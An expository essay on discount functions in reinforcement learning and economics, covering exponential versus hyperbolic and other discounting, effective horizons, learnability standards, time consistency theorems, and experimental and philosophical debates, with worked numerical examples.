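# Exponential discounting, its alternatives, and the conflict with learning

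## Discount functions, horizons and what it means to learn

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people save and spend, and governments use it to weigh present costs against distant benefits. Computer scientists build it into reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A discount function gives the weight an agent puts on rewards at each future time step. The most common is exponential discounting, which many authors call geometric, where the weight shrinks by the same factor with every step of delay. Exponential weights are easy to calculate with and keep an agent's plans stable. They also limit how far ahead the agent looks, which is a problem for learning because learning means giving up some reward now for benefits that tend to come late.

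### The setting

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out definitions general enough to cover almost any task. At each time step, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything the agent has done and received so far. A policy maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, "pull the left lever until it fails, then switch" is a policy. An environment maps the history and the latest action to probabilities over what the agent receives next. A slot machine that pays out six times in ten is an environment.

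The simplest environments in which an agent has something to learn are multi-armed bandits, rows of slot machines whose odds never change. Suppose there are two machines. The agent knows that the left one pays 0.6 on every pull. The right one pays either 1 on every pull or nothing on every pull, and the agent believes the chance that it pays 1 is 1 in 100. A single pull of the right machine would show which is true.

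An agent that plays forever collects an infinite total from the left machine, and also from a good right machine, so plain totals cannot rank its policies. Discounting gets round this. If the weights w have a finite sum, the agent at step k can value a stream of rewards r as

V = (w_k·r_k + w_(k+1)·r_(k+1) + …) / (w_k + w_(k+1) + …).

This is the normalised value: discounted reward divided by the total weight, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give a value between 0 and 1. Where chance is involved, V is an expectation. With exponential weights 1, γ, γ², … the total weight is 1/(1−γ), and the formula becomes

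V = (1−γ)·(r_k + γ·r_(k+1) + γ²·r_(k+2) + …).

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of weight kept from one step to the next, and 1−γ is the discount rate. The left machine is worth 0.6 for any γ. A reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards is worth 0.05 at γ = 0.95.

The optimal policy for an environment is the one with the highest value in it. An agent that does not know its environment cannot identify that policy, and the natural substitute is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected discounted value under the agent's prior beliefs. For the two machines, only two policies are worth considering. One stays on the left machine forever and is worth 0.6. The other tries the right machine once, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise goes back to the left. Its expected value is 0.01·(1−γ) + 0.604·γ, because the trial step yields 0.01 on average and every later step yields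 0.604. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.598, so the Bayes-optimal policy never tries the right machine. At γ = 0.995 it is 0.601, so the trial is worthwhile. The two policies have equal value at a γ of about 0.9933.

Regret is the value an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for the true environment. An agent that stays on the left machine has a regret of 0.4 if the right machine is the good one, and no regret if the right machine is a dud. Usage varies. Leike, like most of the bandit literature, measures regret in undiscounted reward summed over the first m steps, and by this measure a learner does well if its total regret grows more slowly than m.

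### Five discount functions

The weight on a reward can depend on how long the agent must wait for it, or on when it arrives, counted from the agent's start. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore gives each weight two indices, the step k at which the agent is deciding and the step t at which the reward arrives. A discount function is sliding if the weight depends only on the delay t−k, because the whole pattern of weights then moves forward with the agent. It is age-dependent if the weight depends only on the date t.

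| Discount function | Weight at step k on a reward at step t | What the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | 1 up to a last step m, 0 after it | age |
| Moving fixed horizon | 1 if t−k is less than H, otherwise 0 | delay |
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | delay, with an equivalent age-dependent form |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | delay |
| Power | t^(−β), with β above 1 | age |

A finite lifetime suits an agent that knows when it will stop. With a moving fixed horizon, the agent considers only the next H steps, as a chess program does when it searches a set number of moves deep. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then slowly. With κ = 1, a reward ten steps away keeps 1/11 of its weight and one a hundred steps away keeps 1/101. With exponential weights at γ = 0.95, the corresponding fractions are 0.60 and 0.006. Economists often use hyperbolic weights to describe how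 people choose. But the sum of these weights is infinite, so the normalised value, which divides by that sum, is undefined. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the whole expression for the weights to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and leaves the weights' behaviour much the same.

Exponential discounting fits under both headings. If we write the weight by the agent's clock, as γ^t, then at step k every remaining weight contains the common factor γ^k, which multiplies every option equally and so changes no choice. No other sliding function has this property, so exponential discounting is the only sliding rule that never leads an agent to abandon its own plans, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955.

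### How far ahead an agent looks

An exponential discounter gives some weight to every future step, so strictly speaking it has no horizon. In practice it has one. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the number of steps ahead that hold half of the remaining weight. For exponential weights, the share of weight lying beyond the next h steps is γ^h. Setting γ^h = 1/2 and solving for h gives

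effective horizon = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

At γ = 0.95 this horizon is about 13.5 steps, at γ = 0.99 about 69, and at γ = 0.999 about 693. For γ close to 1 the formula is nearly 0.69/(1−γ), so dividing 1−γ by ten makes the horizon about ten times longer. The formula doesn't depend on the agent's age, so an exponential discounter looks exactly as far ahead after a million steps as it did at the start. A power discounter's horizon grows in proportion to its age.

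Hutter's paper gives the correct formula for the horizon in its table of discount functions, but its introduction omits the reciprocal and prints the horizon as roughly ln(1/γ). That version would give an agent with γ = 0.95 a horizon of a twentieth of a step, and the horizon would shrink towards zero as γ rose. Hutter correctly remarks that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

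Half is an arbitrary share, so Leike lets it vary and defines a horizon that holds all but a fraction ε of the weight. With ε at 0.01, the horizon is 90 steps at γ = 0.95 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing beyond this horizon can change the normalised value by more than 0.01. This limits what knowledge can be worth. A discovery that raises every reward from 0 to 1, but only from step 91 onwards, adds less than 0.01 to the value of an agent with γ = 0.95, so the agent will not give up more than that to make it. Hutter makes the same point with games, noting that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task.

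### Samuelson's formula and the chance of death

The exponential formula comes from economics. Paul Samuelson introduced it in his 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility", but he did not recommend it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) gives his model in modern notation, where a person's utility k periods from now is multiplied by (1/(1+ρ))^k. This is exponential discounting with γ = 1/(1+ρ). Economists call ρ the discount rate, and when it is small it is close to 1−γ (at γ = 0.95, ρ is about 0.053 and 1−γ is 0.05).

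*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from income by watching how the person spreads a sum of money over time. To infer satisfaction from spending, Samuelson needed a rule for how people trade one date against another, and chose a constant discount rate "for simplicity". Samuelson also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of satisfaction, and disavowed any link between the formula and welfare. Frank Ramsey, who had used discounting in 1928, went further and called the practice "ethically indefensible".

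Economists adopted the model anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. They point out that earlier writers had treated impatience as a mixture of many motives, which the new model reduced to one number. The idea that a rational agent *ought* to discount exponentially came later. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a recent philosophy paper, traces it to Strotz's theorem and to the axioms that Tjalling Koopmans and others published in the 1960s.

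Uncertainty about survival, one of the motives that Samuelson's formula absorbed, gives the formula a literal meaning. John Rae, the Scottish economist who founded the study of such choices in 1834, thought that people save less where life is uncertain ("Sailors and soldiers are prodigals"). Lattimore and Hutter mention a corresponding justification for exponential weights, in which the agent dies with probability 1−γ at each step and cares about nothing after its death. The chance of being alive after h steps is γ^h, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards before death equals the exponentially discounted sum. At γ = 0.95, the agent faces a 5% risk of death per step and lives 20 steps on average. The effective horizon is then a half-life, the time the agent has an even chance of surviving.

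Other discount functions can also be interpreted as survival probabilities. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) treats the weight on step h as the probability that an episode lasts at least h steps. The paper assumes that the average episode length is finite, which rules out the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+h) but allows h^(−p) for any p above 1. Exponential weights correspond to the special case in which the chance of the episode ending at the next step is the same however long it has already lasted.

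On this reading, the discount rate is a fact about the world. An agent could value every moment of its life equally and still discount exponentially, because it might not survive to receive later rewards. Nobody is free to choose γ, since a lower discount rate would be correct only for an agent in less danger. This reading also assumes that the agent cannot influence the risk. If some actions are deadlier than others, the danger should be part of the description of the environment, because a single constant will not capture it.

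### Two ways to say that an agent has learned

Theorists have two main standards for a successful learner, and they treat the discount function in opposite ways.

Asymptotic optimality concerns how well an agent does as it ages under a fixed discount function. At each step, the gap is the difference between the best value still available from the history the agent has actually produced and the value of what the agent goes on to do. The agent is asymptotically optimal in a set of environments if this gap goes to zero in every one of them. Leike distinguishes several strengths of the property, depending on whether the gap must go to zero with certainty, only in expectation, or only on average over time.

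The other standard is vanishing regret. It measures value once, from the first step, and lets the discount rate go to zero, so that γ goes to 1. A set of environments is a learnable class if one policy's regret goes to zero in all of them in this limit. The policy must be the same for every environment because the agent does not know which one it is in, but many results allow it to depend on γ. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial for a research programme in AI alignment, calls learnability with a γ-dependent policy "non-anytime". Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a regret bound of this type for an algorithm whose parameters must be chosen for the target discount rate.

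In the example of the two slot machines, a policy that tries the right-hand machine once meets both standards. It is asymptotically optimal because it plays perfectly after the trial. Its regret is zero if the right-hand machine is good and 0.6·(1−γ) if it is a dud, which is 0.006 at γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The Bayes-optimal policy meets only the regret standard. With γ fixed at 0.99, it stays on the left-hand machine forever, so if the right-hand machine is good, the gap from the optimal value is 0.4 at every age. Once γ exceeds 0.9933, the Bayes-optimal policy tries the right-hand machine, so its regret also goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

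In other environments a policy can meet one standard and fail the other. Both Leike and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) describe a bandit in which one machine always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and a policy that pulls the bad machine on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each mistake lowers the policy's value at that step by at least 1−γ. With γ fixed, the gap from the optimal value keeps returning to at least that size, so it does not converge to zero, although its average over time does. Regret measured from the first step is small because the mistakes become so rare. It is about 0.064 at γ = 0.99 and just under 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

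The opposite failure needs a trap, an action that permanently damages all later rewards. Leike, following Hutter, takes two environments that differ only in the first step. In one, action A leads to reward 0 forever and action B leads to reward 1 forever; in the other, the actions are swapped. For any policy and any γ, regret is at least one half in one of the two environments, so the pair is not a learnable class. Yet every policy is asymptotically optimal in both, because nothing the agent does after the first step makes any difference, and even an agent stuck at reward 0 is doing as well as it still can.

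An agent can be asymptotically optimal despite an early disaster, and it can have vanishing regret despite making mistakes, if they are rare enough. Vanishing regret seems closer to what people want from a learner, since it counts the harm the agent does while learning. But it doesn't describe how the agent behaves at any particular discount rate, which is where the conflict with exponential discounting begins. At a fixed rate, the agent's horizon never lengthens, and never trying the better machine can be rational. Lowering the rate towards zero makes the trial worthwhile, but only by replacing the agent's preferences with more patient ones.

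## Why exponential discounting keeps plans stable

Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days. But once the 30 days have passed, they take 100 dollars immediately rather than wait a day for 110. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use this example to introduce preference reversals, in which an agent drops its plan even though it has learned nothing new.

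Hyperbolic weights produce the reversal. Suppose a person values money in proportion to the amount and gives a payment d days away the weight 1/(1+d). Thirty days ahead, the 100 dollars is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the 110 dollars is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the person plans to wait. On day 30, the 100 dollars is worth 100 and the 110 dollars is worth 55, so the person takes the 100 dollars. The two options are both worth 10 nine days before the first payment, and after that the person prefers the 100 dollars.

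Under exponential discounting, the 110 dollars is always worth 1.1γ times as much as the 100 dollars, because it always arrives one day later. At γ = 0.95 per day this ratio is 1.045, so the person prefers to wait both when asked a month ahead (22.4 against 21.5) and on the day (104.5 against 100). At γ = 0.9 the ratio is 0.99, so the person takes the 100 dollars both times.

A reversal can leave an agent worse off than if it had never made the plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) has an example with a gym membership. The agent initially values going home at 0, buying a membership and using it at 1, and buying one without using it at −1. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 give these values if the rewards are −1 for buying now, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step after that. The agent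 therefore buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 it gets from going home. It goes home without exercising, which is the worst of the three outcomes by its original weights.

### The condition for consistency

An agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by its weights today remain best by its weights at every later age. Reacting to news does not count as a change of plan, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible observation.

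Let w(k,t) be the weight that the agent puts at step k on a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number α_k such that

w(k,t) = α_k · w(1,t) for all t from k onwards.

In other words, the agent's weights at each age must be a rescaling of its original weights.

Rescaling is enough because α_k multiplies every policy's value equally, as the common factor in exponential weights does, so the policies keep the same order. Weights on dates before k don't matter because those rewards are in the past.

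As time passes, a consistent agent can change its weights on future dates only by a common factor. Suppose an agent's only choice is between a reward of 0.4 at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂. It weights these dates in the ratio 2 to 1 at step 1, but in the ratio 3 to 1 at step k. Measured in units of the weight on t₂, the options are worth 0.8 and 1 at step 1, so the agent plans to take the later reward. At step k they are worth 1.2 and 1, so it takes the earlier one. Whenever the two ratios differ, some pair of rewards causes such a reversal, so a consistent agent must keep the same ratio between every pair of future dates. A weight of zero must also stay at zero, because if the agent later gave that date some weight, it would come to want a reward it had been indifferent to.

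By the theorem, any list of weights for the dates with a finite sum gives a consistent discount function, as long as the agent uses the same list at every age. A finite lifetime and power discounting are both consistent for this reason.

Strotz's result follows if we also require the function to be sliding, so that w(k,t) depends only on the delay and we can write it as f(t−k). Setting k = 2 in the theorem gives f(t−2) = α₂·f(t−1). Hence f(1) = f(0)/α₂, f(2) = f(0)/α₂², and in general

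f(d) = f(0)·γ^d, with γ = 1/α₂.

These are exponential weights. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, reached the same conclusion for a person planning future consumption in continuous time. The conclusion holds however small γ is, so an agent that cares almost nothing about tomorrow is as consistent as a patient one.

The claim that exponential discounting is the only temporally consistent form is true only if the weights restart from the present at every step. People often leave out this condition, as *Partial Identifiability* does. In *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026), an investor who wants to reach a target level of wealth discounts non-exponentially, but the problem is still time consistent because the discount function always measures time from the original starting date.

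### A row of exits

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which inconsistency leaves an agent with no reward. The agent walks past a row of exits, one at each step. The first exit gives a reward of 1/2, the second 2/3, and the nth n/(n+1). The agent can leave once and collect that exit's reward, or walk on and receive nothing at that step.

Suppose the agent has a fixed two-step horizon that moves with it, covering the current step and the next. At the first exit it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and walks on, intending to leave at the second exit. At the second exit it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and walks on again. The next exit is always a little better, so the agent postpones forever and earns nothing. Its weights fail the rescaling test because at step 1 it gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0, while at step 2 it gives both the weight 1.

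An exponential discounter at the start values the nth exit at γ^(n−1)·n/(n+1). At γ = 0.95 the first five exits are worth 0.500, 0.633, 0.677, 0.686 and 0.679, so the agent plans to leave at the fourth. When it gets there, it compares 0.8 for leaving now with 0.95 × 5/6, or about 0.79, for leaving at the next exit, and leaves as planned. The best exit is further along the row when γ is higher, which is a problem only at γ = 1, where each exit is worth more than the one before and there is always a reason to wait.

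The two-step agent does badly because it gives the next step as much weight as the present one. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 is also inconsistent, but it leaves at the first exit because the second is worth only 1/3 to it. Any agent with a decreasing sliding function eventually leaves if it gives the next step less weight than the present one, because the gain from waiting shrinks towards zero. Chess programs have the same kind of horizon as the two-step agent, but Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely run into serious trouble because few games reward players in this way.

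An agent that can foresee its own reversals can bind itself in advance, as a recovering alcoholic does by pouring the drink away in the morning. If it cannot, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose the best response to what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has a stable solution. In the exits example, a two-step agent that expects to walk past the second exit will take the first, and one that expects to take the second will walk past the first, so it earns something in either case.

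### Three properties that are easy to confuse

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that economists had often treated as one. Each can be stated using the two payments of 100 and 110 dollars.

- **Stationarity** concerns questions asked on the same day. Someone who prefers 110 dollars tomorrow to 100 today also prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30. Moving both payments by the same amount does not change the choice.
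- **Time invariance** concerns the same question asked on different days. Someone who today prefers 110 dollars tomorrow to 100 on the spot will have the same preference when asked again in 30 days.
- **Time consistency** concerns the same two payments considered on different days. Someone who today prefers 110 dollars on day 31 to 100 on day 30 still prefers it when day 30 comes.

Any two of these properties imply the third. If someone with stationary and time-invariant preferences today prefers 110 dollars on day 31 to 100 dollars on day 30, stationarity implies that they also prefer 110 dollars tomorrow to 100 dollars today. Time invariance implies that they will have that same preference on day 30, so they will keep to the original plan. Rearranging these steps proves the other two cases.

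| Discount function | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, constant γ | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic | no | yes | no |
| Moving fixed horizon | no | yes | no |
| Finite lifetime | no | no | yes |
| Power | no | no | yes |
| Exponential, γ changing with age | yes | no | no |

The last row describes someone who discounts exponentially on any given day but at different rates on different days. With γ = 0.95 today, this person plans to wait for the 110 dollars. If γ has fallen to 0.9 by day 30, they take the 100. Sliding functions are time invariant by definition, so they are consistent only if they are also stationary, which requires exponential weights. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that even a weakened form of stationarity can force the weights to be exactly exponential.

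Most discounting experiments question people only once, so they test only stationarity. Halevy tested stationarity, time invariance and time consistency with first-year students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between 100 dollars and a payment of 99 to 110 dollars a week later, first with the 100 dollars available immediately and then with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later they made the immediate choice again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent, but 15 of those did not have stationary preferences. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences. A test on a single day would therefore have given the wrong answer about time consistency for 40 students, about a third of the group. Only 12 students showed time invariance without the other two properties, which is the combination a hyperbolic function implies,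 and only 3 of those 12 were more impatient about the immediate payment than about the distant one.

These counts treat even a one-dollar change in the amount a student required for waiting as a change of preference. If we allow a difference of one dollar, 70 of the 117 students were consistent. Some of the remaining inconsistency may have little to do with discounting. Halevy suggests that students who were short of cash on one of the two dates took whatever they could get that day. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment on one of the dates, 21 answered differently on the other. The study is small and involves modest sums, but it shows that a theory of reversals based on hyperbolic weights alone leaves out much of what people do.

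A group can also have one of these properties without the others. Suppose two people discount exponentially, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.99, and the group's weights are the average of theirs. At the start, each weight is 94.5% of the previous one, but after fifty steps it is about 98.9%, because the impatient member's weights have almost vanished. The group's preferences are therefore not stationary, and if it restarts the average at every meeting, it will reverse its plans. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that such a group can still be consistent if it gives up time invariance, which in this example means always counting from the date of its first meeting.

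### Whether rationality requires exponential discounting

Callender argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that Strotz's theorem does not show that a rational agent discounts exponentially, though economists have generally taken it to. Someone who today prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, has violated stationarity without changing their mind, and it is hard to see what is wrong with that by itself. Callender gives the example of a person who dislikes eating fish two days running, and so ranks two menus differently depending on what comes before them. The philosopher Schwarz likewise thinks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

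Callender then gives what he considers the best argument for the usual view. Inconsistent preferences expose a person to exploitation, so a rational person is time consistent. Valuing something differently only because of the date is arbitrary, so a rational person is also time invariant. Halevy showed that these two properties together imply stationarity. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that stationarity and four standard axioms about preferences together imply exponential discounting.

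A trader can exploit the hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1. Suppose this person has a claim to 100 dollars on day 30. The trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 110 dollars on day 31, and the person agrees. On day 30 the trader offers 56 dollars for the new claim. The person now values that claim at only 55 dollars, so they accept and end up with 56 dollars instead of 100.

Callender replies that this requires a trader who knows when the person's preferences will change and at what prices. Few of us meet such traders, and a weakness that nobody exploits may do no harm. This is a fair point about traders, but the two-step agent loses everything at the exits without anyone exploiting it, and the gym member likewise pays for nothing. How much consistency matters depends on the choices an agent will face. Lattimore and Hutter's definition requires consistency in *every* environment, which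 is reasonable for an agent meant to cope with anything but excessive for a person who will never face a choice like the one at the exits.

Callender's second objection is that people change. If someone buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago, we find this odd rather than rational. People change partly because they get new information, which a policy that covers every history already allows for. But what they value can also change, and Callender sees no general reason why the earlier preference should take priority. A defender could reply that only ultimate preferences need to stay fixed, such as the wish to eat whatever ice cream one will most enjoy. But then almost any behaviour can be redescribed as consistent, and no experiment could show that someone had broken the rule.

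Callender thinks time invariance is no easier to defend. Dates matter to us because we age, our circumstances change and we eventually die. Philosophers usually answer that these are preferences about ageing and death, and that only a "pure" preference about time would be irrational. Callender doubts that we can separate the two. A world in which time passes and nobody ages is so unlike ours that preferences suited to it tell us little about how to plan. He accepts exponential discounting as a norm where conditions are stable, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning, but suspects such cases are rare.

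*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses the same argument but supports both premises with a single idea, that an event's position in time should not matter in itself. On one reading, it should not matter whether an event is past, present or future. An agent that follows this rule keeps the same ranking of two dated rewards as the present moves forward, so it is time consistent. On the other reading, the calendar date should not matter, which gives time invariance.

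The obvious counterexample to the second premise is a birthday. Champagne is worth more on the day than a week later, and nobody thinks this is irrational. The paper favours Katie Steele's reply, which is to include the date in the description of the good. Birthday champagne is then a different good from ordinary champagne, with a higher utility, and the discount function doesn't need to depend on dates. This also answers part of Callender's objection, since ageing and danger can be included in the description of outcomes in the same way. The reply doesn't help an experimenter who sees only choices and has to guess how the person describes them, but it works better for someone designing an agent, who writes down the rewards and the weights separately.

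It is harder to explain why anyone who accepts temporal neutrality should discount at all. The paper's argument allows the gap between two rewards to matter, which is all that discounting requires. The paper also considers a stricter condition that ignores the gap. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer it even if the blue car came today and the red one in a hundred years. This condition forces the discount rate to zero. John Rawls, whom the paper cites as a defender of neutrality, denied that nearness alone could justify preferring a smaller present good to a larger future one. His view seems closer to the strict condition than to neutrality about only the present and dates. The paper's argument therefore settles the shape of the discount function, but not the rate, and only for someone who is neutral about the present and about dates but not about delays.

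### Discount factors that depend on the situation

So far we have assumed that the weight on a reward depends only on time. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption and asks what form of discounting a set of rationality axioms would imply. The agent moves between states and ranks prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there.

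Four of the seven axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, and they ensure that the agent ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility U. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that never arise. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its plans for the future in the same order just before it takes an action and just after. The seventh limits the influence of the distant future. As n grows, the value of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another must approach the value of never switching.

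From these Pitis derives the following equation for the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

U(s, a then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

Here s′ is the next state, R is a reward, and Γ is a discount factor that can differ for each combination of state and action. The proof resembles the one for the rescaling theorem. The agent ranks the same plans in the same order before and after the action. Two expected-utility functions that give all the same rankings, including of gambles, can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is R and the multiplier is Γ, and no axiom requires Γ to be the same for every state and action.

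Plans stay stable for the same reason as under exponential discounting. The weight on a future reward is the product of the factors along the way. Once the agent has passed a state, that state's factor multiplies all remaining rewards equally, so it cannot change a choice. If the state includes the agent's age, age-dependent discount functions also fit the equation, with Γ as the ratio between one weight and the next. Exponential discounting is the special case where this ratio is constant.

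Pitis uses a walk along a cliff to show values that a fixed γ cannot express. There are three parallel paths, and walking forever is worth 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back. Pitis assigns values to some plans that involve jumping, and shows that no fixed γ below 1 fits them all. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best plans make the high path worth less than the middle one. With a fixed γ, each step on a path has only one adjustable number, its reward, which determines both the value of taking one step before jumping and the value of staying forever. A variable discount factor adds a second adjustable number.

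The factor Γ can exceed 1 in some states, as long as discounting prevails in the long run. Earlier theorists ruled this out because an agent that repeated the same action in the same state forever would then accumulate an infinite total. Pitis answers that many such sequences are impossible, so a rational agent needs no opinion about them. In chess, for example, a player cannot keep repeating the same opening pawn move. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar condition from the economists John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang. Their factor depends on the state and need only be below 1 on average over the long run.

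Several of the argument's assumptions can be disputed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which builds on the same framework, acknowledges that theorists dispute both dynamic consistency and the independence axiom of expected utility. Callender's changing person would reject dynamic consistency outright. Pitis also assumes that preferences depend only on the current state, not on the date or history. An agent can always meet this requirement if its state records enough of the past. For example, someone who dislikes eating fish twice in a row would be in a different state after eating fish. But the assumption then rules out very little, and the number of states can become unmanageable.

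The case for a fixed γ is partly practical. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) observes that many reinforcement learning systems use an exponential factor mainly to keep training stable. Pitis proves that a fixed γ need not distort the agent's best choice. For any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards gives the best policy, and any policy that departs from it only once, the same value as the agent's true utility. These rewards are R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ·E[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility of acting optimally afterwards, so calculating them requires already knowing U*. The values also stop matching for policies that keep departing from the best one, and an agent that has not yet found the best policy has to choose among such policies. In the cliff example, the fixed-γ model still ranks the high and middle paths in the wrong order.

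## How far discounting can depart from exponential before plans break

Few real agents meet the condition for consistency exactly. A computer rounds its weights, a planner can look only so many steps ahead, and people's patience changes as they age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little.

Their theorem covers an agent that always takes the action that looks best by its current weights, without foreseeing that the weights will change. Its loss is the value of the best plan minus the value of what it actually does, both by its weights at step 1. Writing w(k,t) again for the weight at step k on a reward at step t, the distance between the weights at two neighbouring steps is the total difference over all the dates still to come:

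D(k, k+1) = |w(k,k+1) − w(k+1,k+1)| + |w(k,k+2) − w(k+1,k+2)| + …

The theorem then says that

loss ≤ D(1,2) + D(2,3) + D(3,4) + …

If we add a small ε to the bound, we can stop the sum once all the remaining rewards together are worth at most ε by the original weights.

Suppose the agent planned A but switches to B when its weights change. B is at least as good as A by the new weights. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two plans' rewards differ by at most 1 on any date, so going back to the old weights changes the comparison by at most D. B is therefore worse than A by at most D under the old weights. Each later change of weights adds at most its own distance to this loss.

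Take an agent that uses γ = 0.95 for ten steps and γ = 0.949 from step 11 on. Its original weights are 0.95^t, which add up to 19, so no plan is worth more than 19. From step 11 its weights are 0.95^11 · 0.949^(t−11), which match the old ones at step 11 and then fall slightly faster. The weights change only once, so the bound is a single distance:

0.95^11 · (1/0.05 − 1/0.051) ≈ 0.569 · 0.392 ≈ 0.22.

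The agent loses at most 0.22 out of 19, or a little over 1%.

We joined the weights at step 11 because the distance depends on their scale, even though the agent's choices do not. For example, an exponential agent that restarts its weights at 1 on every step never changes its plan, but the distance between its neighbouring lists of weights is 1, so the bound grows forever. Rescaling the same weights to 0.95^t makes every distance zero.

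Lattimore and Hutter also apply the theorem to a planner that has consistent weights but can calculate only N steps ahead. Each step adds one new date to the calculation, so the distance is the weight on that date. With γ = 0.95 and N = 20, the bound is more than 4 out of a maximum of about 12, which is a fairly weak guarantee. With N = 100, it is about 0.1 out of nearly 19.

### Small changes add up

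A long series of small changes can still ruin a plan. Lattimore and Hutter show this with an agent that ignores the current step and gives the same small weight to every later step up to a deadline. Suppose the weight is 0.01 and the deadline is step 101. The agent can start a job at any step. The job gives a reward of just under 1 per step until the deadline, and the reward per step is slightly higher the later the job starts.

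Under the agent's original weights, starting at step 2 is worth almost 1. But at each step, waiting forfeits only that step's payment, which the agent ignores, and slightly raises all later payments. The agent therefore waits until the deadline and collects at most one payment, worth about 0.01. Only one weight changes from each step to the next, by 0.01. A hundred such changes limit the loss to at most 1, and the agent loses about 0.99. Rounding errors are therefore harmless only if their total stays small.

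The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a hyperbolic agent. With κ = 1, the agent gives the next few dates weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. One step later, it gives the same dates weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The differences add up to 1. Rescaling one of the lists does not help, because hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so multiplying by anything other than 1 makes the distance between the lists infinite. In a task that lasts 100 steps, the bound is 100, but no plan is worth more than 5.2 by the original weights. The agent may still do well. At the row of exits, the hyperbolic agent collected a reward and the two-step agent did not.

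### Games among an agent's successive selves

The idea of treating an agent's later selves as other players in a game goes back to Strotz. According to *Variance strikes back* (2025), Pollak and then Peleg and Yaari formalised it, with one player for each step.

In a small example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent at step 1 can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, at step 2 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

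| Plan | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then stop | 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on to the end | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that does not foresee the change goes on, intending to continue to the end, but stops at step 2 and gets 5. An agent that foresees it knows that going on leads to 5, so it stops at once and gets 8. If the second agent could bind itself at step 1 to continue to the end, it would get 9, so precommitment is worth up to 1 to it by its step-1 weights.

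The second agent has followed a subgame-perfect plan. Under such a plan, whatever has happened so far, the player whose turn it is can't do better, judged by its own weights, by changing its action while the others keep to the plan. If a game has a last step, we can find a subgame-perfect plan by working backwards from that step. For games without a last step, Lattimore and Hutter solve longer and longer finite versions and show that some of these solutions converge to a subgame-perfect plan for the endless game.

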